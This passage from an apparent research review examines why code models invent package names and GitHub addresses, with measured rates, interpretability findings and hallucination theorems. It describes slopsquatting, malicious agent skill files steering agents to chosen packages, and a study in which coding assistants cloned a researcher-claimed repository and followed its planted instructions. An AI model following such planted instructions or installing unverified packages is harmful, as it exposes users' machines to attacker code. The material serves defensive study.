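A model can also join parts of two real names. The invented npm package `react-codeshift` combines the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `securehashlib`, offered to a user who wants to store passwords safely. The name combines `hashlib`, a real Python module, with "secure", which is what the user asked for.

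Researchers have not convincingly explained why models invent more packages in some languages than in others. Krishna and colleagues found fewer invented packages in JavaScript than in Python or Rust, and suggest that npm has so many packages that a made-up name is more likely to exist by chance. But Spracklen and colleagues had found more invented packages in JavaScript than in Python, and Churilov reports that they also attributed this to npm's size. Npm's size is a weak explanation if it can account for opposite results. Churilov, who also found Python worse, points instead to Python's mixture of naming styles (single words, underscores, dots and hyphens), which gives a model more ways to assemble a plausible name.

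### How far invented names are from real ones

Spracklen and colleagues computed the Levenshtein distance from each of 76,489 invented Python package names to the nearest real one. This distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one name into the other.

| Distance to the nearest real package | Share of invented names |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 13.4% |
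| 3 to 5 | 37.9% |
| 6 or more | 48.6% |

About a fifth of the names were at a distance of 10 or more. These distances don't show how a name was formed, and the paper doesn't use them to sort names into misspellings, merged names and pure fabrications, though retellings of the study often label the three groups that way. For example, `google-protobuf` is seven insertions away from `protobuf`, so by comparison with that package it would fall in the "fabricated" group, although its origin is obvious.

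Small edit distances are just as hard to interpret, because the registries hold so many names that an invented one can be a single letter away from a real package the model has never come across. Churilov found that 81 of the 104 shared names were within two edits of some registered package, and 54 were within one, but considered this uninformative.

Spracklen and colleagues also looked for the invented Python names in the registries of other languages. They found 8.7% of them on npm and under 1% in eight other registries combined, which they interpreted as models confusing Python with JavaScript. Some of the matches must be coincidences, since npm had roughly nine times as many packages as PyPI, but others surely reflect real confusion. For example, `google-protobuf` is the correct name of the JavaScript package for Protocol Buffers.

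The team expected many of the invented names to belong to packages that had disappeared from PyPI. It identified 12,871 such packages, but only 133 of the invented names, or 0.17%, were among them. The team concluded that the precise causes of invented names, including the role of how models split words into tokens, remain an open question.

### Rare, changed and private functions

A model may also go wrong because it has rarely seen the right name. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, measured this with CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks. Each task is an unfinished program that uses an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service and ends with a comment describing the next call, which the model has to write. The researchers checked each answer by testing whether a dummy function with the same parameters as the real one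 would accept the call.

They then counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. The share of valid calls fell steeply as the functions became rarer:

| Model | Over 100 appearances | 11 to 100 | 10 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 84% | 37% | 12% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90% | 70% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 79% | 39% |

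In 53% of its failures on the rarest functions, GPT-4o called a function that doesn't exist. In another 34% it called the right function with the wrong parameters, and in the remaining 13% it called a real function meant for a different job. Jain and colleagues chose functions with a similar spread of required parameters in each rarity group, so the rare ones shouldn't have been much harder to call. Their counts of how often each function appears are only approximate, because the code GPT-4o was trained on isn't public.

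These models are now old, but newer ones seem to have the same problem. Spracklen and colleagues compared questions about topics popular in 2023 with questions about topics popular earlier. All 16 models they tested on Python invented more packages for the 2023 topics, which the researchers blamed partly on training data that ended too early. Churilov put the same questions to five models from late 2025 and early 2026, for which 2023 was no longer recent, and found the same gap in every model. Across the five, 3.1% of package mentions were invented for the 2023 questions and 2.3% for the earlier ones when the questions came from the programming forum Stack Overflow. For questions written by a language model, the shares were 5.4% and 4.8%. An early training cut-off can't explain the gap in these newer models. A likelier reason is that people have written less about the newer packages, though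 the two sets of questions may also differ in other ways.

Changes to a library create a similar imbalance. When a function is replaced after ten years, the model may see ten years of examples with the old name and only a few months of examples with the new one, so the old name can remain more probable. This is why models kept writing `tf.Session()` long after TensorFlow had replaced it. Deleted packages are different because most of them probably never had many users to write about them.

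*Hallucination Inspector* describes how a model rewriting a program for a different API may call the right new function but invent the code around it, such as the lines that create the objects the function needs or that use its result.

Private code, which the model has never seen, should be the extreme case. Gao and colleagues list it among the field's open challenges but do not measure its effect. The closest evidence is the last column of CloudAPIBench, which includes functions that never appear in The Stack v2. Even those functions belong to public services with published manuals and predictable names. A company's own function, such as `load_exam_results()`, could have been given any name, so the model has to guess it unless the relevant file is in the prompt.

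### Requests that assume something exists

Sometimes the invention starts with a user who asks for a package or an API that doesn't exist. Krishna and colleagues found that models produced code with nonexistent packages nearly twice as often for these requests as for ordinary programming requests. They caution that they tried far fewer requests of this kind, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Dasu and colleagues' results with mostly impossible requests are consistent with this finding.

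A model may import a nonexistent library because the prompt names it. In the training data, a request to use a named library is nearly always followed by code that imports it, and the model only has to copy the name from the prompt. A request can also assume that more libraries exist than do, without naming any. One template used by Krishna and colleagues asks for five libraries that do a given job. If only two exist, the most natural continuation of the numbered list is still a third item.

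### Whether models recognise a name

None of this rules out that a model carries some internal sign that a name is unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in three small open models, two versions of Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3.1. As a model reads, it represents each token by a long list of numbers, *x*. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites this list as a sum of a few patterns chosen from a large dictionary:

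*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*.

Each *d* is a fixed direction, each *a* measures how active that direction is, and *b* is a constant. Most of the *a*s are zero for any given token, so researchers can see what the active ones have in common.

The team asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. Some directions were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, whatever the type of name. One was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" but not on the real titles. Like `google-protobuf`, these made-up titles combine familiar parts into a name that doesn't exist.

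To find out whether the models use these directions, the researchers added a multiple of a direction *d* to the model's internal state *x*, making it *x* + *αd*. With the "unknown" direction added, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer almost every question. Removing that direction made it decline much less often, so it answered questions about people and films it knew nothing about. The effects were weaker in the larger models, and *αd* had to be about twice the size of *x*.

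In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's research site. The model's internal features for "I can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, these features stayed active and the model said it didn't know. When they artificially activated the features for known names, it named a sport more or less at random.

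The same study traces one natural hallucination. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. It had recognised his name but didn't know his papers. Features for familiar names were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline instead. Something similar could happen with code. A model has seen pandas thousands of times, so it may answer a question about the library even when it doesn't know the parameter in question. These studies didn't test that, and the researchers warn that the features they identified are only part of the mechanism. For example, activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan.

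Later work gives more reason for caution. In an August 2025 example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, telling a model to act as a preschool student made its "I don't know" features more active, and it avoided a question about the square root of 27 that it could otherwise answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that a model's internal states show whether it is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. Errors unconnected with anything in the question are fairly easy to detect, but those that come from the same recall process as correct answers are much harder to detect and more common on popular topics. `google-protobuf` looks like the harder kind, since every part of the name comes from true facts about Protocol Buffers.

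Researchers have applied these methods to code, but mostly to judge whether a whole program is correct. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reviews classifiers that predict errors from a model's internal state and finds that they work well on the kind of material they were trained on. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, as Ferrando and colleagues did. According to a summary in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), that study found directions that predict incorrect code but none that reliably predict correct code. Neither result shows whether a model recognises the name of a package.

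*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on package names. It starts with a request for Python packages that work with the tools of ECMWF, a European weather-forecasting centre. Llama 3.1 8B listed two real packages, `cffi` and `iris`, alongside `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`, which don't exist in Python. (`ecmwfr` does exist in R, a language for statistics.) The researchers argue that the model has trouble telling real names from plausible ones, and doesn't simply lack knowledge, because it got some of the names right in the same answer.

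To find where in the model this happens, they take the scores *z* for the next token at the start of the answer and compute

*R* = log Σ exp(*z* of invented names) − *λ* log Σ exp(*z* of real names),

where *λ* sets how much the real names count. A high *R* means that the model leans towards the invented names. They then work out which parts of the model affect *R* most and retrain only those. *R* covers only the first step of the answer, but the retraining makes each invented name less likely as a whole and the real names more likely. The retrained models also invented fewer packages on requests that weren't used in the retraining, so the line between real and plausible names is at least partly something a model can learn.

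The most direct evidence comes from a simpler experiment, in which Spracklen and colleagues showed four models a mixture of real and invented package names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the four were right more than 75% of the time, even about names they had invented themselves. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.89 out of 1 for both precision and recall on its own names. CodeLlama did worse because it classified nearly every name as valid.

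Models often write an invented name even when they have information that would expose it, so the claim that nothing separates real names from invented ones is too strong. One likely reason they still write it is timing. A model answering a yes-or-no question about `google-protobuf` can use the whole name, whereas a model writing the command has to choose `google` before the rest of the name exists. The information isn't reliable enough to replace checking the registry.

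### When the guess is right

Google's login library for Python has the import path `google.auth`, and its package is `google-auth`. Google's storage library has the path `google.cloud.storage`, and its package is `google-cloud-storage`. A model that had seen only the import paths could infer both package names by changing the dots to hyphens. The same reasonable inference turns `google.protobuf` into `google-protobuf`, but that library's package is `protobuf`.

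Gao and colleagues describe this as a tension between hallucination and generalisation. A model has to go beyond its examples to be flexible, but it risks inventing things whenever it does. A model that never applied the rule would avoid `google-protobuf`, but it also couldn't give the install command for any package whose command it hadn't seen. The import path doesn't show which packages are exceptions, because that depends on the name somebody chose when registering the package. The only way to be sure of that name is to have seen it or to look it up.

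## How often packages are invented and how attackers exploit it

Researchers can count the package names a model invents by looking up each name in the package registry. Spracklen and colleagues presented the first large count at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They gave programming questions to 16 models from 2023 and 2024, including three commercial models from OpenAI and 13 open models, whose weights anyone can download. About half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The 16 models produced 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code.

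Import names can differ from package names, so code doesn't always show which packages it needs. Install commands name the packages, but they appeared in only 7% of the output. So the team also showed each program to the model that had written it and asked which packages the program required, then asked the same model which packages the original question called for. Any name missing from the lists of PyPI and npm packages on January 10, 2024 counted as invented.

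The models mentioned packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of these mentions were of invented packages, with 205,474 different names. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, while the lowest rate among open models was 13.63%, from a small version of DeepSeek Coder. Rates rose steeply at high temperatures. GPT-3.5 invented 31.8% of its packages at the highest temperature OpenAI allows, and the open models wrote more invented names than real ones at their highest settings.

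When the team ran prompts ten more times, 58% of the invented names reappeared more than once, including the 43% that reappeared every time. But 81% of the invented names were each written by only one of the 16 models.

### Rates in 2026

Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the earlier figures. It gives two rates for each model. The rate per mention is the share of package mentions that are invented, which Spracklen and colleagues also measured. The rate per response is the share of responses that contain at least one invented package.

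| Model | Per mention | Python only, per mention | JavaScript only, per mention | Per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

All five models invent packages at per-mention rates between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 5.2% average of the older commercial models. The best rate has hardly changed, although models have become much better at programming. The comparison is rough because Churilov took package names from the code and install commands rather than asking the models for lists. The questions had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates misleadingly low.

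GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per response, mainly because it declined almost a third of the questions or returned no usable code for them. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller of the two Claude models, invented fewer packages than Sonnet, whereas Spracklen and colleagues had found that smaller models in a family tend to invent more. Churilov has no explanation for this.

These figures no longer show the large gap between commercial and open models, but model size may explain much of the old gap. The only open model among the five, DeepSeek V3.2, has 671 billion weights, while most of the open models in the older study had between 1 and 34 billion. Small open models still do badly. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights and measured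 hallucination rates from 16.1% to 47.9% per mention.

All five models did worse in Python, whereas Spracklen's had invented 15.8% of Python packages and 21.3% of JavaScript packages.

The 104 package names that all five models invented (88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript) make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names.

Churilov tested the models without tools, so the figures don't cover coding agents, which can run commands and look a name up before using it. They also don't cover models released after March 2026.

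### Checking names against the live registries

The hard part of such a count is establishing that a name doesn't exist. Churilov at first compared the names with package lists from 2025, which wrongly marked packages as invented if they were registered after the list was made but before the test. For the November version, Churilov queried the registries directly. He ran two independent lookups for each name, repeated both at least 12 hours later, and counted the name as missing only if all four lookups failed to find it. If the lookups disagreed or a server didn't give a clear answer, he classed the name as unknown.

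Someone may also register a package after a model has invented its name. Churilov therefore compared the creation date of each existing package with the time of the response, and still counted the name as invented if the package was created later.

These checks, together with stricter rules about what counts as a package name, lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The responses were the same as before, and only their classification changed. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections removed 296 mentions:

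- 189 were import names of real packages, in code that was correct. They resemble the `PIL` that programs import after installing Pillow.
- 51 were packages that already existed when the model named them.
- 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name, for example because they contained spaces.
- The remaining 12 were unclear cases and a spelling variant.

So Python's mismatch between import names and package names caused most of the false alarms. Some false alarms probably remain, because the table Churilov used to match the names covers only about 1,157 common imports.

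### How the method changes the result

Djire and colleagues found another source of false alarms. PyPI doesn't list the modules of Python's standard library, such as `math` and `json`, because they come with the language. If a model includes `json` among the packages a program needs, a check against PyPI alone will count it as invented.

To measure the effect of this mistake, the team asked its eight small models to recommend packages and calculated the rates with and without it. Under ordinary sampling, the mistake raised the Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3% of mentions, or 7.6 points. The effect was largest, at 9.4 points, when the models also reviewed and revised their own lists, one of several defences the paper compares. In Ruby the effect never exceeded 2.5 points.

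Spracklen and colleagues asked models for lists of packages, which can easily include standard modules. Their Python rates may be somewhat too high because these modules could have been mistaken for invented packages. Churilov checked for the same mistake and found no standard modules among the names counted as invented.

The rate also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose a model answers ten questions. Nine answers list one real package each, and the tenth lists eleven packages, five of them invented. The rate is 25% per mention (5 out of 20) but only 10% per response. Averaging the invented share of each answer gives 4.5%. Djire and colleagues report both the per-mention rate and the average share per answer. For the smallest Qwen model writing Rust, these differed widely, at 63.1% and 39.8%, because its longest lists contained the most inventions.

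The prompt can have the largest effect on how often models invent packages. For *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui tested six models in May 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the much older CodeLlama 7B. On 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a standard set of Python problems, none of the 1,134 answers imported an invented package. They then wrote 100 prompts that asked for obscure or made-up libraries, and 244 of the 600 answers imported a package that didn't exist.

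The first result doesn't show that models have stopped inventing packages, because the BigCodeBench tasks involve well-known libraries and seldom require an unfamiliar package name. CodeLlama 7B also invented no packages on these tasks, although it had invented 26% of the packages it mentioned in Spracklen's tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented none either, but in Churilov's tests it invented 5.13% of the Python packages it mentioned. A programmer who stays with NumPy and pandas may never see an invented package, while one who keeps asking for specialised tools will probably see them regularly.

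Dasu and colleagues found in September 2026 that larger models are only somewhat better at resisting requests that name a fictional package. Models with up to 7 billion weights produced hallucinated code for 88% of requests for plausible but nonexistent software, compared with 61% for models with at least 80 billion. The difference was much larger for requests that were mathematically impossible or self-contradictory, with rates of 84% for the smaller models and 32% for the larger ones. A large model can often work out that a task is impossible, but it can't determine by reasoning alone whether somebody has published a package.

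The models in that study caught 86% of misspelled names of real packages but accepted 94% of plausibly spelled fictional names. One answer described a fictional package as a Microsoft product, which gives the reader a reason not to check. These rates measure how easily a false request misleads a model, not how often models invent packages in ordinary use.

### Slopsquatting

If an attacker has registered an invented name, the install command succeeds instead of failing, and the attacker's code runs on the user's computer. According to Hillah and colleagues, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this attack in April 2025, and the software developer Andrew Nesbitt popularised it. The word combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", an older trick in which attackers register misspellings of popular package names to catch people who mistype them.

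A model can give the same wrong name to everyone who asks a similar question, whereas a typing error affects one person at a time. If several companies' models make the same mistake, as with Churilov's 104 names, an attacker who registers one name can reach users of all those models. Registration is free on PyPI and npm, and neither registry reviews a new user's first upload.

Attackers can't register every invented name. Some of the shared npm names begin with a prefix that belongs to an organisation, so outsiders can't use them. PyPI prohibits certain names and treats some spelling variants as the same name. PyPI's security team reviewed an earlier version of Churilov's list and reported that these rules left 41 of the Python names open to registration.

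Hillah and colleagues found two packages on PyPI that their models imported when prompts mentioned them by name. Both had been registered within the previous six months, and neither listed an author. They may well be legitimate, and the researchers don't accuse anyone, but a registry lookup can't distinguish a legitimate new package from a malicious one. Any count based on lookups will therefore miss an invented name that somebody registered before the test.

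### What has happened to invented names

Before the term for this attack was coined, the security researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models had invented. Spracklen and colleagues report that people downloaded it and that other software came to depend on it. Aikido, a security company, says Alibaba was lucky that Lanyado registered the name before an attacker did.

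A better-documented case is `react-codeshift`, an npm name that combines parts of the names of two real tools. Nobody had published a package under that name until Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, registered it on January 14, 2026 to keep attackers from taking it. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that 237 projects on GitHub already contained instructions to run it.

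Eriksen traced the name to a single change to one project in October 2025, which added 47 model-written "skills", text files of instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular kind of task. At least two of the files included an instruction to run `react-codeshift`. About a hundred people copied the project with the files in it, one user copied the files into more than 30 other projects, and somebody translated them into Japanese. A model had to invent the name only once for it to spread through copying.

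The package had about 74 downloads on the day Eriksen registered it, and then between one and four a day. Eriksen says that an unused name typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from automated copying and security scans, and none after that. He concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skill files. This is plausible, but the numbers are tiny, and download counts don't identify who made the request. Eriksen's package contained nothing harmful, and none of the 237 projects was major.

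*Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes how attackers can also use malicious skill files to steer an agent towards packages they have chosen.

Churilov's study gives an idea of how often people register invented names. The list of shared names was online by mistake from April 30 to November 7, 2026. By then, somebody had registered 1 of the 104 names on the list and 24 of the 2,178 other invented names, or about 1% of each group. Publishing the names had no visible effect, but the groups are small, and the comparison could reliably have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to more than 10%.

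The one registered name from the published list belongs to an empty package. Of the other 24, one had carried malware, which npm removed, and one was an empty package whose owner said it reserved the name. The remaining 22 contain files that Churilov didn't inspect. Some may be ordinary new projects or packages registered, like Eriksen's, to keep attackers from using the name. Even the malware doesn't prove slopsquatting, because the attacker may have chosen the name without consulting a model.

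At least 23 other names that the models suggested had once belonged to malware. A model may have learned such a name from text written while the package was online, or it may have invented the same plausible name as the attacker. Churilov regards these names as natural targets for a new attack. This is more convincing for the ten on PyPI, where the packages are gone, than for the 13 on npm, which has replaced the malware with placeholders that keep the names occupied.

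### Wrong addresses on GitHub

Models may have to guess the owner of a GitHub project as well as the name of a package. A project's address combines its owner's name with its own, and people tend to remember only the project's name. If a user tells a coding agent to download a project by name, the agent has to supply the owner. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call exploiting wrong guesses "HalluSquatting" in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*.

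Researchers asked six models for the command to download each of 15 well-known projects, 100 times per model. For five projects created between 2013 and 2018, the models gave a wrong address in 0.9% of cases on average. For ten projects created in 2025 and recently popular on GitHub, the average was 92.4%. In 53 of the 60 combinations of a model with a recent project, the model never gave the right owner.

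The researchers attribute the difference to training data, because the models got a project right only if it was older than their training cut-off. The 92.4% comes from ten projects chosen for being new and popular, so it isn't comparable with the package rates. A model trained later would presumably get these ten projects right but make the same kind of mistake with newer ones.

A wrong address is dangerous if a stranger can claim it. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the model named an owner that didn't exist on GitHub, so anyone could have opened an account under that name. The researchers claimed one such address and put test instructions for AI systems there. They then asked six coding assistants, including Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, to download the real project. The assistants downloaded the researchers' version and followed its instructions in 20% to 65% of attempts,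 depending on the assistant and the type of instruction.

Searching the web first prevented most of the errors. Across 1,381 usable answers from Cursor's command-line version, 93.4% of addresses were right when the agent had searched, and 99.1% were wrong when it hadn't. But agents with a search tool don't always use it. In Cursor, Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of its attempts at the recent projects and never gave a wrong address. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% and was wrong 71.5% of the time. Google's Gemini CLI searched in about 15% of attempts, and 82% of its usable addresses were wrong.

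Small changes in wording also affected whether an agent searched. When the researchers told Cursor to clone (download) one of the projects, it searched in 95% of attempts with a Gemini model and in none with Claude Sonnet. When they asked it to print the command for cloning the project, it searched in 10% of attempts with Gemini and 80% with Claude Sonnet. None of the nine wordings they tried was safe with every model.

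## What has been proved about avoiding errors and keeping variety

An agent that searches before it answers makes fewer mistakes, but it still writes its own commands. The argument about search engines doesn't account for such an agent, because its third step is that only quoting verified text eliminates invented names. Several theorems relevant to that step treat a language model as a simple mathematical object. Their conclusions therefore don't depend on how any particular model works, but they rest on assumptions that code only partly satisfies.

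### Writing valid text and recognising it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show how to use any language model to judge whether a text is valid. They then prove that a model that judges badly must also write invalid text.

Each text in a finite set of plausible texts is either valid or an error. *V* is the set of valid texts, *E* is the set of errors, and |*V*| and |*E*| are their sizes. The training data contain only valid texts. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, the model gives each text *x* a probability *p*(*x*). Its error rate *err* is the total probability of the texts in *E*.

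To test the model as a judge, one shows it a text from the training distribution half of the time and a randomly chosen error the other half. The model accepts a text as valid if *p*(*x*) is greater than 1/|*E*|. If *m* is the share of texts it misjudges, then

*err* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*.

The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. *δ* is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the total that the training distribution gives to those same texts.

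The proof covers the judge's two kinds of mistake. Suppose the judge accepts a tenth of all the errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model writes one of them more than a tenth of the time. Now suppose the judge rejects valid texts that make up a tenth of the training distribution. The model must then give a tenth of its probability, to within *δ*, to texts below the threshold. Valid texts account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that probability, because each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. Errors account for the rest. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of text makes up only half of the test.

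Kalai and colleagues argue that *δ* is close to zero after pretraining. If it weren't, the model could predict the training text better by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down by the same factor, and ordinary training would find that improvement. A small *δ* is a weak form of calibration, meaning that a model's probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days.

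GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.89 in the experiment that asked it whether package names were real, but that score does not give *m*. The formula uses the probability that a model would write each name, not its answer when asked about the name. The formula also describes models straight after pretraining, and GPT-4 Turbo had further training.

### Names seen only once

Judging whether an answer is correct is hardest when the facts follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues model this case with questions that each have one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others. Their example is birthdays, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next person's.

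Let *N* be the number of training examples and *s* the share of them whose question appears exactly once in the data, with a real answer and not "I don't know". If every question has at least *k* wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%

*err* ≥ *s* − 2/*k* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

The number of facts the model has seen only once indicates how much it hasn't seen at all, though it doesn't necessarily get those facts wrong. If 20 of the first 100 questions have come up only once, roughly 20% of the next questions will be new. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing and works for any distribution, given enough data.

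Suppose a company trains a model on 100 million examples, each asking which package does a particular job and giving one name as the answer. Every question has 1,000 plausible wrong answers, and 20 million of the questions appear only once. Then *s* is 20%, the second term is 0.2% and the third is 1.5%, so a model with *δ* = 0 invents a package for at least 18.3% of questions. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some model with *δ* = 0 gets close to this limit, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in this example. With only a million examples and the same *s*, the third term grows to 11.8% and the guaranteed minimum falls to 8%.

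The example assumes that package names follow no pattern, but many do, such as `google-cloud-storage`. The theorem also doesn't explain `google-protobuf`, because the correct name, `protobuf`, appears many times in public code. The theorem fits rare names better. As expected, GPT-4o made far fewer valid calls to rare cloud functions than to common ones, though that experiment didn't measure facts seen only once.

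The theorem extends an earlier one from Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They considered a model that writes without a prompt, and training documents that each contain at most one arbitrary fact, such as who ate a tuna sandwich where last Tuesday. In the simplest version, all unseen statements have on average the same probability of being true. With a probability of at least 99%,

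hallucination rate ≥ *s* − miscalibration − 300 *F*/*H* − 7/√*n*,

where *s* is now the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of documents *n*, *F* is the number of true facts of the kind in question, and *H* is the number of false statements that look like them. If half of the posts about lunch contain a fact that appears nowhere else, about half of the lunch posts that a calibrated model writes will be false.

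Kalai and Vempala say that hallucination is not inevitable. They find no statistical reason for a model to get a fact wrong that appears several times in the training data or follows a rule, as in arithmetic. They suggest that a model may still get such facts wrong because it has limited room to store them.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) treats recalling patternless facts as remembering which items belong to a set, when the true items are rare among the plausible ones. If memory is too small to store the set exactly, the most efficient strategy is to be highly confident about some items that don't belong to it, even if the training data are perfect. This may explain errors about well-documented packages, but the theorem covers patternless facts, and package names do have patterns.

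None of these formulas predicts an actual model's error rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) experimentally tested the link between once-seen facts, miscalibration and hallucination. The numerical relationship varied a good deal with model type, model size and the data, so the paper relies only on the general pattern.

### A lookup table that says "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model does not have to hallucinate. They describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations such as 3 + 8. It responds "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. A model that outputs a random training document also never hallucinates, provided that the documents contain no errors.

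The lower bound still holds for the lookup table, because the table isn't calibrated. In the package example, a table of all the training questions could answer about 80% of future questions correctly and say "I don't know" to the other 20%. The people in the training data always gave a name, so the table puts 20% of its probability on a reply they never used. This makes *δ* about 20%, and the guaranteed minimum of 18.3% − *δ* drops below zero.

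The table loses almost no correct answers by declining. If the names really follow no pattern, a guess among 1,001 possibilities is right about once in a thousand times. A calibrated model answers the 20% of questions that the table declines, but gets nearly all of them wrong. If the names do follow a pattern, declining loses more correct answers, because a model could have used the pattern to get some of those questions right.

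The table alone is much like a search engine, which seems to support the argument. The calculator doesn't fit the argument, because it gives correct answers that nobody stored, as in Chiang's example of compressing a file of sums. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can't both match its training distribution and avoid errors on facts it has no way of knowing. But companies don't have to keep a model matched to that distribution. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after the later stages of training, which also aim to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations survive these stages largely because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", and they propose scoring the tests differently.

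### Is everything new a hallucination?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove the theorem that comes closest to the claim about search engines. They define innovation as the total probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. If the training data are true, a model that hallucinates must be innovating. They prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data doesn't prevent this as long as the model keeps making new statements.

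This result is close to the two assumptions behind it, which come from Kalai and Vempala: true statements are rare among all possible ones, and once the training data are known, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Suppose one unseen statement in a thousand is true. On average, 99.9% of the new statements a model adds will then be false, whichever ones it produces, because by assumption nothing distinguishes the true ones.

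The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for programs. The tutor's program for finding pupils whose marks are slipping was in no training document, but it was still far more likely to work than a random string of the same length. The rules of Python and the pandas manual make some unseen programs much more likely to work than others. For package names the assumption is only partly wrong, because naming conventions help predict which names exist but have exceptions. It stops being true for package names once the system can look a name up.

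### New text without errors

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study a game between an adversary and an algorithm. A language here is any infinite set of strings, and both players know a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly chooses one language from the list and shows one of its strings each turn, in any order, as long as every string in the language eventually appears. The algorithm replies each turn with a string the adversary hasn't shown. It wins if, from some turn onwards, all its replies belong to the secret language.

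The algorithm gets no feedback on whether its replies are right. It can check whether a string belongs to any given candidate, but it isn't told which candidate is the secret one.

In an older version of the game, introduced by Mark Gold in 1967, the algorithm has to name the language. Gold proved that this is impossible even for quite simple lists of candidate languages. Suppose the candidates are all the sequences of whole numbers with a constant step, including those that run for ever in both directions. Given 7 and 10, the algorithm can't determine where the sequence starts, or whether the step is 3 or 1. But 13, 16 and 19 must belong to the sequence, so the algorithm can keep producing correct numbers without ever identifying the sequence.

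Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm wins their game for every numbered list of candidates. A string that the adversary has already shown doesn't count as a correct reply, so the algorithm writes only new text, and after finitely many mistakes all of it is valid. This contradicts the third step of the argument about search engines, at least for an algorithm with no limit on its learning time.

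### Retreating to smaller sets

A simpler strategy is to use the first candidate on the list that contains everything shown so far. It fails if that candidate contains the whole secret language and other strings too. The adversary only shows strings from the secret language, so no string it shows ever rules out the candidate, and the algorithm may keep making mistakes forever.

The winning algorithm therefore uses small sets where it can. In turn *t*, it takes the first *t* candidates and drops any that lack a string already shown. From the rest, it keeps each candidate that lies inside every earlier candidate that wasn't dropped. These form a chain of sets, each inside the one before, and the algorithm replies with a new string from the last and smallest set.

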